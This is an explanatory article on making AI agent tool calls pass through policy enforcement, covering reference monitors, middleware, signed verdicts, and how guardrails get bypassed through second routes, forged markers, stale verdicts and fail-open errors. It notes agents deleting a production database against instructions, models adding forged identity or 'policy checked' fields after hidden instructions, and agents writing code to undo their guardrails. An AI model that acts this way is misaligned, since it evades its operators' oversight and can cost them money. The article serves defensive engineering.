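# Ensuring that every AI agent action passes through policy evaluation: middleware, signed verdicts, logs and negative-path tests

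## The policy layer of an agent and what it means to bypass it

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works toward a goal by using tools, for example to search files, send email, edit databases or pay people. The model chooses its own steps and sometimes chooses badly, so many operators put a policy layer between the model and its tools. This layer consists of the components that decide whether an action may run and block it if it may not. An action that reaches a tool by another route bypasses the policy layer and runs as if there were no policy. Preventing such bypasses is an old problem in computer security that has become current again with agents.

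### From text to a payment

A language model produces only text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests that name an operation and give its arguments. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's whole run as a sequence of such calls. The runtime, which is the ordinary program hosting the model, reads each call and passes it to an executor. The executor carries out the operation using the access it holds, such as a password or an open database connection. Nothing outside the model changes until the executor acts. The resulting change, or a disclosure of information to someone outside, is the effect.

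For example, a customer complains to an online shop's support agent about order 7713, and the agent proposes refunding $40 to the original payment account. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to $100 to that account and holds larger ones for a human. The model emits a refund call with the order number, amount and destination, and the runtime forwards it to the executor, which has the shop's credentials at the payment company. The executor then sends the payment instruction, and the $40 is refunded without any of these components checking the refund against the policy.

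To apply the policy, engineers add two components. The decision point evaluates the proposed action against the policy and issues a verdict. The enforcement point intercepts the call and blocks the action unless the verdict allows it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, takes this split from conventional access control, where it lets people change the rules without changing the application. Both components are necessary. Even if the decision point returns "deny" every time it should, the action still runs if no component enforces the verdict.

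*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) presents the procedure as a short algorithm. The enforcement point intercepts a call c, and the decision point evaluates it against the policy and the current state, such as the agent's remaining budget. The system logs the decision. If the call is denied, the caller gets an error and nothing runs. If the policy requires approval, the system asks for it, and a refusal also returns an error. If the call is allowed or approved, the system makes any edits the decision prescribes, such as cleaning up an argument, and executes the edited call c′.

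A verdict is either allow, deny, or hold for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves the hold for actions that are lawful but consequential, and treats it as the difference between control over actions and control over data. In the shop, the $40 refund gets an allow verdict at once. A $150 refund is held, and gets an allow verdict only after a human approves it.

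### Why a rule in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to impose the refund limit would be to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The rule only changes what the model is likely to output. If the model outputs a $400 refund anyway, no component between it and the executor would stop the refund. Baracaldo cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing, and blames the reliance on instructions where access control was needed.

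*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured agent failures on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Many of the tools in these tasks run any well-formed call. A cancellation tool of this kind checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it without checking the fare rules, which are in a document the model is instructed to follow. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap older model, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error, so an operator reading the transcript would have seen a completed task.

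Reddy and colleagues then put four small deterministic checks in front of the tools, and success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of trials. With gpt-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a run they did not replicate, and the checks fired in 43 of 250 trials. Some of those 43 may have been false alarms, since one of the four checks was right only 5% of the time on the smaller model. The checks added little on the benchmark's retail tasks, which makes sense because the tools there already refuse forbidden calls.

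Rules in the prompt help somewhat. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the organization's rules to the system prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 of 300 risky cases. The experiment withheld facts that the model needed to apply the rules, so a fuller prompt might well do better. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that 36.8% of the state-changing calls from an undefended model with 26 billion parameters broke the written policy, even on the more lenient reading of one clause. All these numbers come from preprints that evaluate their own proposed defences, and stronger models probably break fewer rules. But a lower violation rate isn't enough for a shop that wants every refund above $100 approved before it goes out.

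Not every rule can have hard enforcement. Baracaldo gives the example of a rule against sycophancy, which nobody knows how to check deterministically. The refund rule is easy to check because it only requires comparing one number with a limit and one account with another.

### The reference monitor

The standard for a component that does this job comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The report dealt with computers shared by many people, not all of whom had clearance for everything stored there. It addressed the threat of a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's data. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. A reference monitor has to meet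 three requirements.

- **Always invoked.** If the operator suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- **Tamper-proof.** A check that a program can alter is worth nothing.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test the monitor completely. Otherwise they cannot know that it works correctly, or that it is always invoked.

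Anderson applied the list to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a kind. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of GCOS III ran in a mode that suspended the memory check, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson adds in the report's second volume that the check must cover all programs, including the operating system.

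An agent's runtime is in roughly the same position as GCOS III. The model can only request actions, and the runtime carries them out, often with broad credentials and a lot of code written without security in mind. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three of Anderson's properties for a monitor called ARM. It runs in a separate process from the model, its rules are deterministic layers that people can test one by one, and every tool call passes through it because it is the only proxy between the model's client and the tool server. The last property depends on the paper's assumption that no other path to the tools exists, and ARM's code cannot ensure that this is true of a given company's deployment.

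### Complete mediation

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the "always invoked" requirement its current name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied this to a system's whole life, including start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses anything that isn't explicitly permitted, such as a refund to an account that the shop's policy never mentions.

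For an agent, complete mediation comes to this:

∀ e ∃ v : time(v) < time(e), outcome(v) = allow, action(v) = action(e)

Every effect must be produced by an action that an earlier verdict specifically allowed. A bypass is any effect without such a valid verdict.

The formula starts from effects because a list of tool calls can be incomplete. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the runtime dispatches tools covers only the actions that the agent declares. If the agent runs a script that issues a refund through the payment company, the declared action is only "run a script". The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) raises the related difficulty that one action can have effects across several tools, other agents and outside services. If issuing a refund also sends the customer's details to a courier, either the refund verdict must cover that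 disclosure or the disclosure needs its own verdict.

The requirement runs in one direction only. An allow verdict whose refund never happens, say because the payment company is down, violates nothing.

The equality at the end means that a verdict for $40 does not cover $400, and a verdict for the original account does not cover a different one. It also matters for the algorithm in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, where the decision point evaluates c but the tool runs c′. This is probably harmless if the policy layer itself changed c to c′, but the verdict then has to name c′. Otherwise the record shows permission for one action and the execution of another.

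The formula as written lets one verdict cover more than one effect. Suppose the runtime issues a $40 refund on order 7713, the payment company's confirmation gets lost, and the runtime tries again. Two refunds go out, both match the same verdict, and the formula is satisfied. Zhou and Zhang mention this hazard of retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown. The formula must also require that a verdict cover at most one effect.

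### Bypass and two failures that resemble it

The shop can issue a wrong refund even when nothing bypasses the policy layer. Suppose the person writing the policy mistakenly types a refund limit of $1000 instead of $100. The agent proposes a $900 refund, the decision point allows it, and the executor pays. Mediation was complete, but the policy was wrong. *Agenra* (2026) states that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy. Preventing this error requires correcting the policy, because stricter enforcement would still allow the refund.

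A deceived model does not by itself bypass the policy layer, which exists to catch the model's bad proposals. A customer's message might contain hidden instructions to send $400 to a stranger's account, and the model might propose the transfer. If the decision point denies the call and the enforcement point stops it, the transfer never happens and there is no bypass. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes a similar case in which the gate blocks a transfer to a recipient chosen by an attacker but allows the refund the user requested, which uses the same payment tool. *Agenra* requires forbidden calls to be blocked even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

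A bypass can happen without an attacker or a misbehaving model. Someone at the shop wrote a nightly job that retries failed refunds by calling the payment company directly. When the shop later installed a policy layer, nobody remembered the job. Every refund the job sends is a bypass, even if the policy would have allowed it. GCOS III had a gap of this kind by design. Reddy and colleagues' checks also have a small one, because they let a call through when the check itself crashes. That is reasonable in a benchmark but risky in a shop. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that such gaps survive because normal use does not include trying unwanted access paths, so people do not notice them.

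Much of the research on agent policies assumes that the policy layer can't be bypassed. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume, as is standard for reference monitors, that the attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor. *Agenra* assumes that all relevant sends and writes pass through points that its model covers. These assumptions are legitimate in papers about what a policy can express or how fast a program can evaluate it, but someone still has to make them true.

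### What makes a verdict valid

The executor may run on a different machine from the decision point and receive only a message approving the refund. It must check which refund the message refers to, whether the decision point sent it, and whether the executor has already acted on that message. Cryptography has standard tools for each of these checks.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two inputs that share one. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses SHA-256 to tie a confirmation to a complete tool call, so changing any argument voids the confirmation. Because "40" and "40.00" mean the same refund amount but have different hashes, the system first converts each action to one fixed representation, the canonical action, and hashes that.

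Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash is not evidence of who sent a message. A message authentication code provides that evidence by using a secret key. The decision point computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the executor, which has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The decision point signs with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. An intruder who takes over the executor then cannot forge verdicts for other executors, but can presumably still issue refunds through the compromised one without a verdict.

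Neither a code nor a signature prevents someone from copying a verdict and submitting it again. The allow verdict for the $40 refund is just as genuine the second time. The decision point therefore adds a nonce, a value that the executor accepts only once. If a lost confirmation leads to a retry, that executor rejects the repeated nonce and does not refund another $40, provided its list of used nonces survives a restart.

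## Why running stages in order does not prove that the policy stage ran

A shop that would rather not deal with signatures and nonces can rely on the order of its code instead. The runtime parses the model's output into a refund call, evaluates the call against the policy, and then executes it. A diagram of this has three boxes with arrows between them, and it seems to guarantee that no refund goes out unevaluated. OpenAI describes a sample assistant for a private equity firm in much the same way: queries flow through pre-flight checks, input guardrails, orchestration and output guardrails. (A guardrail, in OpenAI's usage, is an automatic check on an agent's input, output or tool calls.)

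The diagram may be perfectly accurate, and refunds can still go out unevaluated.

### What the order establishes

The diagram supports the claim that if a refund went through this pipeline, an evaluation came before it. Complete mediation also requires that every refund go through the pipeline and that the evaluation allowed exactly the refund that went out. Ordinary tests don't establish either requirement. A developer who sends a thousand refund requests through the chat window and finds a thousand evaluations in the log has shown only that requests sent through the chat window are evaluated.

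The executor can't determine by itself whether a request passed policy evaluation. Suppose it receives a well-formed request to refund $40 on order 7713. The request might come from the pipeline after an allow verdict, or from the forgotten nightly job. If the two requests are identical, the executor must either pay both or refuse both, and refusing both would block approved refunds. So either the request must include evidence that only the decision point could have produced, such as a signed verdict, or the shop must ensure that only the pipeline can reach the executor.

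MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues these weaknesses in its public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *CWE-638*, "Not Using Complete Mediation", covers products that don't check access every time someone uses a resource. *CWE-288* covers products that require authentication on one path but not on another. Authentication establishes who is asking, while a refund policy decides what they may do, but the mistake has the same structure. *CWE-841*, the closest match to the pipeline, covers products that need the caller to follow several steps in order but don't enforce that order, so an attacker can skip a step.

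Some of the failures below go around the pipeline. Others happen inside it, with every stage in its proper place.

### A second route to the executor

The nightly job is the plainest example of a second route. An admin page or an old version of the shop's interface could be another. MITRE traces many cases of CWE-288 to web developers who assumed that users could reach a program only through a "front" screen, when anyone could request the program directly. The entry also describes a chip with a protected register that is mirrored at a second address. The access list covers only the first address, so writing to the mirror changes the protected register even though the check at the first address works as designed.

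AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents, has had this problem twice in 2026. Its users assemble agents from blocks, which they connect into graphs. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-45023* explains that the code that runs graphs checked whether a user had enough credits, but running a single block through the external programming interface skipped that check. A user with no credits could run any block for free until version 0.6.59 fixed the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-45023* (2026), the record in the US National Vulnerability Database, classifies it as CWE-841. The severity score was 5.4 out of 10, presumably because only credits were at stake, whereas skipping a refund policy would have lost the shop money.

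The other flaw, which NVD's *CVE-2026-26020* (2026) dates to February, was the reverse. AutoGPT's developers had disabled a block that could write and import arbitrary Python code. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26020*, the direct route enforced the "disabled" flag, but the code that validates graphs did not. Any logged-in user could therefore put the disabled block into a graph and run code on the server. Each route lacked a check that the other had, so a developer could not have avoided both flaws by choosing one route.

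### A kind of call that the check does not cover

A pipeline can also send every call through one route and still check only some of them. MITRE illustrates CWE-841 with a file server that handles three commands through the same dispatcher: log in, retrieve a file, and list files. The retrieval code checks that the user has logged in and owns the file. The listing code has no check, so someone who hasn't logged in can list any directory. A reviewer who read only the retrieval code would find nothing wrong.

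In the shop, the policy stage might look for calls named "refund" and compare the amount with $100. Someone later adds a tool with a different name that refunds several orders at once. The policy stage has no rule for the new tool, so it passes the call on. With Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, it would block the call instead, and somebody would notice on the first day that the new tool didn't work.

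OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, is a good case study because its documentation is frank about coverage. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, warns that agent-level guardrails "don't run everywhere". The kit's controls cover the following:

| Control | When it runs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | On the input to the first agent in a chain | Agents that take over later |
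| Output guardrail | On the output of the agent that gives the final answer | Earlier agents, and tool calls that have already run |
| Tool guardrail | Before or after each call to the function tool that carries it | Function tools without one, hosted tools, built-in tools and handoffs |
| Human approval | Before a tool marked as needing approval runs, even inside a nested agent | Tools without that mark |

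Suppose the shop has a triage agent that reads each complaint and hands refund cases to a refund agent. A developer puts an input guardrail on the refund agent. The guardrail never runs in production, because the refund agent is never first in the chain. But if the developer tests the refund agent by itself, it is first, and the guardrail works every time.

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the kit's JavaScript documentation, excludes from tool guardrails hosted tools and the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. A fuller edition of the page also excludes handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. The kit presents a handoff to the model as something like a function tool but runs it through separate code. A function tool is ordinary code that the developer has wrapped so that the model can call it. According to the fuller edition,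 the method for turning an agent into a tool also has no direct setting for tool guardrails.

OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese page on tools in the Python documentation, explains that hosted tools run on OpenAI's servers. Calls to them never reach a check inside the shop's own process, which is probably part of the reason for the exclusion. It can't be the whole reason, because the file-editing tool always runs in the developer's own environment and still skips tool guardrails. Third-party checks have a similar gap. Arcjet (2026), which sells policy checks for agents, acknowledges in a September 2026 comparison that its own controls for the Agents SDK don't cover hosted tools or handoffs.

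None of this is a defect in the kit, provided that developers read the guide. OpenAI advises them to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, and human approval works this way. The approval setting belongs to the tool, so the run pauses before the tool executes, even if a nested agent makes the call. But the guide's sample code approves every pending action in a loop, which is fine for a demonstration. If a shop copied that code, its hold stage would run every time without anyone reviewing the actions.

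### A trusted "already checked" marker

Some pipelines mark a request once it has passed the check, so that later stages needn't repeat the work. In the shop, the mark might be a field called "policy checked" with the value "true". But anything that can write the request can also write the field. With an agent, the most obvious risk is the model, since it writes the arguments of its own tool calls. Hidden instructions in a customer's message might cause it to add the field.

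The best-known precedent doesn't involve AI. It comes from Next.js, a web application framework made by Vercel. Next.js middleware is code that handles an incoming request before the framework selects a page, and some developers used it to check whether the visitor had logged in. Middleware sometimes requests data from its own application, and that inner request would trigger the middleware again, creating an endless loop. To prevent this, the framework added an internal marker to inner requests and skipped the middleware for any request that carried it. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that the marker had to travel with the request because middleware and page rendering ran in separate processes.

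The marker was undocumented, but a visitor could add it to a request from outside. The affected versions did not verify where the marker came from, so they skipped the middleware, including any login check in it, and served the page. NVD's *CVE-2025-29927 Detail* gives the publication date as 21 March 2025 and lists GitHub's severity score of 9.1 out of 10, as NVD had not made its own assessment.

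The design error was to treat the marker as proof that the middleware had run, when anyone who knew about the marker could add it. Vercel's patch validates the marker and removes it if it is invalid. For applications that couldn't upgrade, Vercel suggested removing the marker from incoming requests before they reach the Next.js server. DIVD (2025), a Dutch institute that warns network owners about vulnerabilities, gave the same advice. With either fix, the marker again indicates that the middleware ran. A shop could similarly delete any "policy checked" field from the model's output and let only the policy stage add one, though this still depends on nobody else being able to reach the executor.

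Applications on Vercel's own platform were never exposed, because routing there runs in a separate system. Vercel calls them "incidentally invulnerable", and the same was true of applications on Netlify and Cloudflare Workers, two other hosting services. The same application could therefore be safe with one host and open to anyone on a company's own server, and its developer could not have discovered this by rereading the login check. DIVD tried to find vulnerable sites by scanning the internet, but closed the case because it could not reliably identify them.

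Vercel also says it does not recommend middleware as the only protection for a page. If the page also checks the login, a visitor who skips the middleware gains very little. OpenAI's advice to put validation next to the tool is the same, and both are right because every route passes through the last component before the effect.

AutoGPT provided a different example in August 2026, in which the verification stage ran in the right order but verified nothing. The platform lets outside services start a workflow by sending a message to a web address, and it verifies a secret in the message before it runs anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72922* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the platform chose its verification code according to the service named in the address, without confirming that the workflow belonged to that service. The sender writes the address, so a sender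 could name a service that had only an empty default verifier.

### Arguments that change after the check

Suppose the policy stage evaluates a refund of $40 and allows it. The next stage converts dollars to cents for the payment company and produces 4,000. The executor, written for a different payment company, treats that number as dollars and sends the customer $4,000. Every stage ran in order and the verdict on $40 was correct, but it doesn't cover $4,000, so the refund bypassed policy evaluation. Two lines of harmless-looking code can cause this without an attacker. Binding the verdict to the final arguments would have caught the change.

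Security engineers call the interval between the check and the action the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Circumstances can also change during that interval while the arguments stay the same. The shop holds a $150 refund on Monday, and a manager approves it on Tuesday morning. Meanwhile, a colleague has refunded the same order by phone, so when the agent's run resumes, it pays the customer a second time. The action still matches its verdict, so it satisfies the formula from the previous section unless the formula also limits how long a verdict stays valid or requires rechecking the order.

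Long pauses like this are normal for agents. According to OpenAI's guide, if a review takes time, developers can store the state of the run and resume the same run later from the stored copy. This avoids keeping a program waiting overnight for a manager, but the interval can then last days instead of milliseconds, and anyone who can edit the stored copy might be able to change the amount unless the application protects it. Under CWE-638, MITRE recommends avoiding caching access decisions as much as possible and invalidating stored privileges whenever policies or permissions change.

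There is little research on how often this happens with agents. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) call *Mind the Gap* the first study of it. Their benchmark has 66 realistic tasks in which an agent checks external data, such as a file or another program's response, that may change before the agent uses it. They tried rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the checked data had changed, and fusing tools, which presumably means combining the check and the action into one step. Together, these measures reduced the rate of such flaws in executed runs from 12% to 8%.

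That is a reduction of only a third, on a small benchmark. The numbers cover the agent's own checks, so they don't show how often a policy layer's verdict goes stale. They do suggest that adding countermeasures around a gap works less well than one might hope, and that closing it takes a mechanism at the point of execution. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, found only one other paper on the subject, which reported the same race in ten open-source browser agents. These agents plan an action on a web page that may change before they carry it out.

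### An error or timeout that counts as permission

The policy stage is itself a program, and it sometimes crashes or takes too long. The developer must decide what the pipeline does then, and often decides without noticing. Consider two ways to write the line after the evaluation:

- if the verdict is "deny", stop; otherwise execute
- if the verdict is "allow", execute; otherwise stop

The two lines behave the same as long as the policy stage returns "allow" or "deny". If it returns nothing because the database is down, the first line pays the refund, while the second fails closed and doesn't pay it. If the shop later adds a "hold" verdict for refunds above $100, the first line would pay those refunds too, because "hold" isn't "deny".

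OpenAI's separate library of ready-made guardrails has an option to raise an exception when a guardrail fails to execute properly, which OpenAI treats separately from a working guardrail finding a violation. Since this is an option, a team presumably shouldn't count on that behaviour without setting it. For agents that do authorized security testing, OpenAI's guide instead tells developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

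If the system fails closed and the decision point is down for an hour, the shop pays no refunds for that hour, and customers complain. A developer under pressure to keep the service running may well choose to fail open instead, which might be fine for a tool that only looks up delivery times. For refunds, failing open is a bad choice because a wrong refund is hard to get back, while a delayed one can still go out later. Outages also needn't be accidental. If very long messages make the evaluation time out, a customer who discovers this can use them to bypass the policy.

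### A check that runs beside the action

Checks take time, so some systems start the check and the agent at the same time and stop the agent if the check fails. This is the default for input guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK. According to the SDK's JavaScript documentation, this minimizes delay, but the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. Developers can instead set the guardrail to finish before the agent starts.

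Suppose the guardrail takes two seconds to recognize a fraudulent complaint, but the agent proposes and executes the refund in 1.5 seconds. The guardrail then raises an error and the run stops. The log shows a correct detection and the developer's test of the guardrail passes, but the $40 has already been refunded. This run violates the condition time(v) < time(e) in the formula for complete mediation.

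Running the check in parallel is reasonable when the agent only produces text, because the application can discard an answer before anyone reads it and lose only the money and electricity used to produce it. OpenAI's guide recommends the blocking mode when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, which is surely true of an agent that can make payments.

Even a blocking input guardrail doesn't evaluate the refund. It examines the customer's message before the model has proposed an amount or an account. A polite, honest complaint passes, and the model may then get the amount wrong by a factor of ten. Arcjet, which sells a competing product, describes a team that adds an input guardrail and then wonders why the refund tool still ran, and concludes that the team has mixed up two jobs. That seems right, because the policy stage has to evaluate the action, which doesn't exist until the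 model proposes it.

### Is careful coding enough?

A sceptical engineer might reply that these are all just bugs, and that a competent team can write the pipeline correctly without any cryptography. For one fixed route she has a point. The whole thing can be very short:

```
def refund(call):
    if decide(call) != ALLOW:
        raise Denied
    pay(call)
```

A reader can verify in a few minutes that every refund follows an allow verdict, provided that no other code calls `pay`, no other program has the payment credentials, and nothing can alter `call` between the second line and the last. An error inside `decide` stops the function before it reaches `pay`. The check finishes before the payment starts, and the code does not rely on a marker as evidence that the check ran. A signed verdict would add little here except protection against an intruder who has already taken over part of the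 program.

That conclusion depends on conditions that must hold for all the code, including code that other people have yet to write. Each new tool, resumed run or sub-agent can make one of those conditions false, even if nobody changes these four lines.

The more places developers have to add the check, the more likely they are to miss one. Suppose the shop has three ways to start an action (the chat window, resumed approvals and the nightly job) and five tools that can move money. If developers put the check on every route separately, they have to add it in 3 × 5 = 15 places. If they miss each one with a probability of 1%, independently, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. A sub-agent that can use the same tools adds five more places and raises the chance to 18%. If developers put the check next to each tool instead, there are only five places and the chance is about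 5%. With a single function that makes all payments, it is 1%. The 1% is invented, and real mistakes aren't independent, since a developer who misunderstands the rule will get it wrong everywhere. But the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact number.

For CWE-288, MITRE recommends sending all access through a single choke point. For CWE-638, it recommends identifying every code path that might reach a sensitive resource and, if possible, creating a single interface that performs the checks. It also recommends coding standards that require developers to use that interface. These standards are needed because the interface doesn't enforce its own use. A developer who has access to the payment company's credentials can still call the company directly.

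Moving an agent from one product to another can also remove the policy stage. OpenAI's guide warns that applications built with the Agents SDK don't automatically inherit Auto-review, which reviews actions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A team that relied on Auto-review in Codex and then rebuilt its agent with the SDK would have to add its own review. Reading the new code for mistakes probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because no line would be wrong. The code would just lack a review that Codex had provided.

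In 2026, AutoGPT's developers fixed three flaws of this kind, on the graph route in version 0.6.48, the direct route in 0.6.59 and the route for incoming messages in 0.6.70. In each case they had already written the check, or at least a working version of it, but it was missing or ineffective on one of the routes. Three flaws in one open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect, don't show how common the problem is across the industry, and AutoGPT's developers may be no less careful than others.

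## Middleware that intercepts each call before it runs

MITRE recommends a single choke point. Engineers usually build it as middleware, which is code between the agent and its tools that handles each call before passing it on. They then don't have to remember to add a check to every new tool, but they do have to make sure that every call goes through the middleware. How hard that is depends mostly on where the middleware runs.

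### One refund, step by step

Suppose the shop's finance team owns the account at the payment company and permits agents to refund up to $500. The support agent has a narrower policy of its own, which holds refunds above $100 for a human. A supervisor's agent has no such hold. When the support agent's model proposes the $40 refund on order 7713, the middleware runs something like this:

```
def mediate(raw_call, connection):
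    try:
        agent = identity_of(connection)
        action = normalize(raw_call)
        verdict = decide(agent, action)
    except Exception:
        return error()
    if verdict == ALLOW:
        return forward(action)
    if verdict == HOLD:
        return hold(agent, action)
    return error()
```

The agent's identity comes from the connection because the model could forge an identity field in the call as easily as a "policy checked" field. With a forged identity, the support agent could pass as the supervisor's agent and escape the $100 hold. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a system with the same two levels of policy. Its platform attaches the identity outside the arguments that the agent controls. An agent that could remove its identity would also escape its narrower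 policy and be limited only by the owner's maximum. The paper's prototype is a simplified version of the production system at Redpanda, the data company where the authors work. Google's agent platform, according to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, assigns each agent a unique ID in the SPIFFE format and authenticates it cryptographically.

Next, the middleware translates the call into the terms of the policy. In OBPE, a component called a connector maps each call to an operation, a resource and a set of fields. If the payment tool takes cents and the policy is in dollars, the middleware should convert the amount at this step. No rule can restrict a field that the connector leaves out, so Millstone and colleagues want the middleware to deny such calls unless another control covers them.

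The code then forwards `action`, the version it evaluated, instead of `raw_call`. Suppose the model's output contains the amount twice, first as 40 and then as 400. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the middleware evaluated 40 but forwarded the original text, the payment company might read 400.

Middleware that edits calls needs similar care. If it removes a forbidden "destination" field from a refund, the payment company might fill in a default account. Millstone and colleagues therefore let the middleware drop a field only if the connector's specification establishes that omitting it leaves the stored value unchanged. Otherwise the middleware must deny the call.

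OBPE starts every call at "deny". A matching rule from the owner can raise the verdict to "allow", and after that either policy can only tighten it. With the order deny < hold < allow, this comes to

verdict = min(owner's verdict, agent policy's verdict)

For $40, both policies return "allow" and the refund goes ahead. For $150, the minimum of "allow" and "hold" is "hold". For $600, the owner's policy returns "deny", and nothing in the agent's policy can change that. The order of the rules doesn't affect the minimum, and adding a restriction never loosens the result. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties for most of OBPE's controls, under conditions that include complete mediation.

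After an allow verdict, the middleware forwards the call with the shop's credentials, which the agent never receives. After a hold verdict, it stores the call without sending it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source tool of the same name as a firewall for agents. The tool suspends the agent and checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has decided. That suits a team watching a dashboard, but not a manager who approves refunds the next day. In OBPE's design, the agent gets a "pending" status, and the hold becomes a denial if nobody decides in time. However, the published prototype only holds calls, and resuming them requires Redpanda's production system.

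If the middleware can't establish the identity, load the policy or finish the evaluation, OBPE fails closed, as the `except` branch does here.

The response also passes through the middleware. OBPE can remove records, delete fields or mask text before anything reaches the model. A payment confirmation might include the customer's home address, for example, and an agent that never receives the address can't pass it on. But the middleware needs to know which part of the response is the address, and few tools declare this. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers described the structure of their output.

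### Three places to put the middleware

The refund looks different depending on where the middleware intercepts it, and so do the ways around the check.

| Placement | What the middleware receives for a $40 refund | What avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| A hook in the agent's own process | A call named "refund" with its arguments | Code that doesn't use the hooked library, or that alters the hook |
| A separate gateway | The same call, sent as a message | Any other connection to the payment company |
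| The operating-system or input/output boundary | A web request, encrypted unless a proxy decrypts it | Programs that run outside the boundary |

A hook is the easiest kind of middleware to install. With AEGIS, a developer adds two lines to a program, and the tool modifies the libraries through which the program talks to language models. When a model's response contains a tool call, the hook extracts the name and arguments, sends them to a separate decision service and waits for the verdict. AEGIS supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also hooks into existing frameworks, and it evaluates each call against fixed rules. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, it attaches to extension points that the frameworks already provide, such as LangChain's callbacks and the middleware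 pipeline of Microsoft's own Agent Framework.

AEGIS collects all the text in a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a query. It then applies the operator's own rules, which could include a refund limit. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, it blocked all 48 attacks they had selected. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries containing an "or" that looked like an injection. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

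The perfect score mostly shows that the patterns match the techniques they were written for, and the paper acknowledges that new variants may get through. The false-positive rate is more informative, though it too comes from the developers' own sample. At that rate, 1,000 agent calls a day would produce about 12 false alarms.

The paper's threat model excludes calls made outside the modified libraries, despite its subtitle, "No Tool Call Left Unchecked". For example, the shop's nightly job calls the payment company without consulting a language model, so the hook has no model response to intercept.

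*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general objection that today's governance tools run inside the same process as the agent, so the agent and its guard share one trust boundary. It quotes the documentation of Microsoft's toolkit, which describes the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Code in a process can usually change anything else in that process. In Python, a program can undo a hook like AEGIS's with a single line that puts the original function back. A hook also checks only the arguments of a call, so it has no control over a second program that the tool starts.

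They are arguing for their own design, an operating system for agents, but Microsoft's description supports them on this point. How much it matters depends on whether the agent can run code. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) warns that an agent able to write code could use it to bypass its own guardrails, but adds that most agents in companies don't have unrestricted code execution. The shop's support agent can only emit calls to a fixed list of tools, and a hook can handle every call. For a coding agent with a shell in the same process, a hook alone would be a poor choice.

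Running the policy layer in a separate gateway keeps it out of the agent's reach. ARM, the monitor in *Causality Laundering*, is a proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. MCP has no built-in policy check before a call runs, as Microsoft notes. ARM adds one by presenting the same list of tools to the agent and passing on only the calls it allows, so neither the model nor the tools need to change. Its enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, which a person could read in an afternoon. This makes it feasible to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the monitor, which wasn't feasible for GCOS III, although ARM also depends on Python and an operating system.

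If a gateway crashes, calls routed through it don't run, so the system fails closed by default. With a hook, the developer has to decide what happens when the decision service doesn't respond. But a gateway can check only the traffic that reaches it. Millstone and colleagues point out that removing a tool from the list the agent receives doesn't help much, because the tool may still accept calls.

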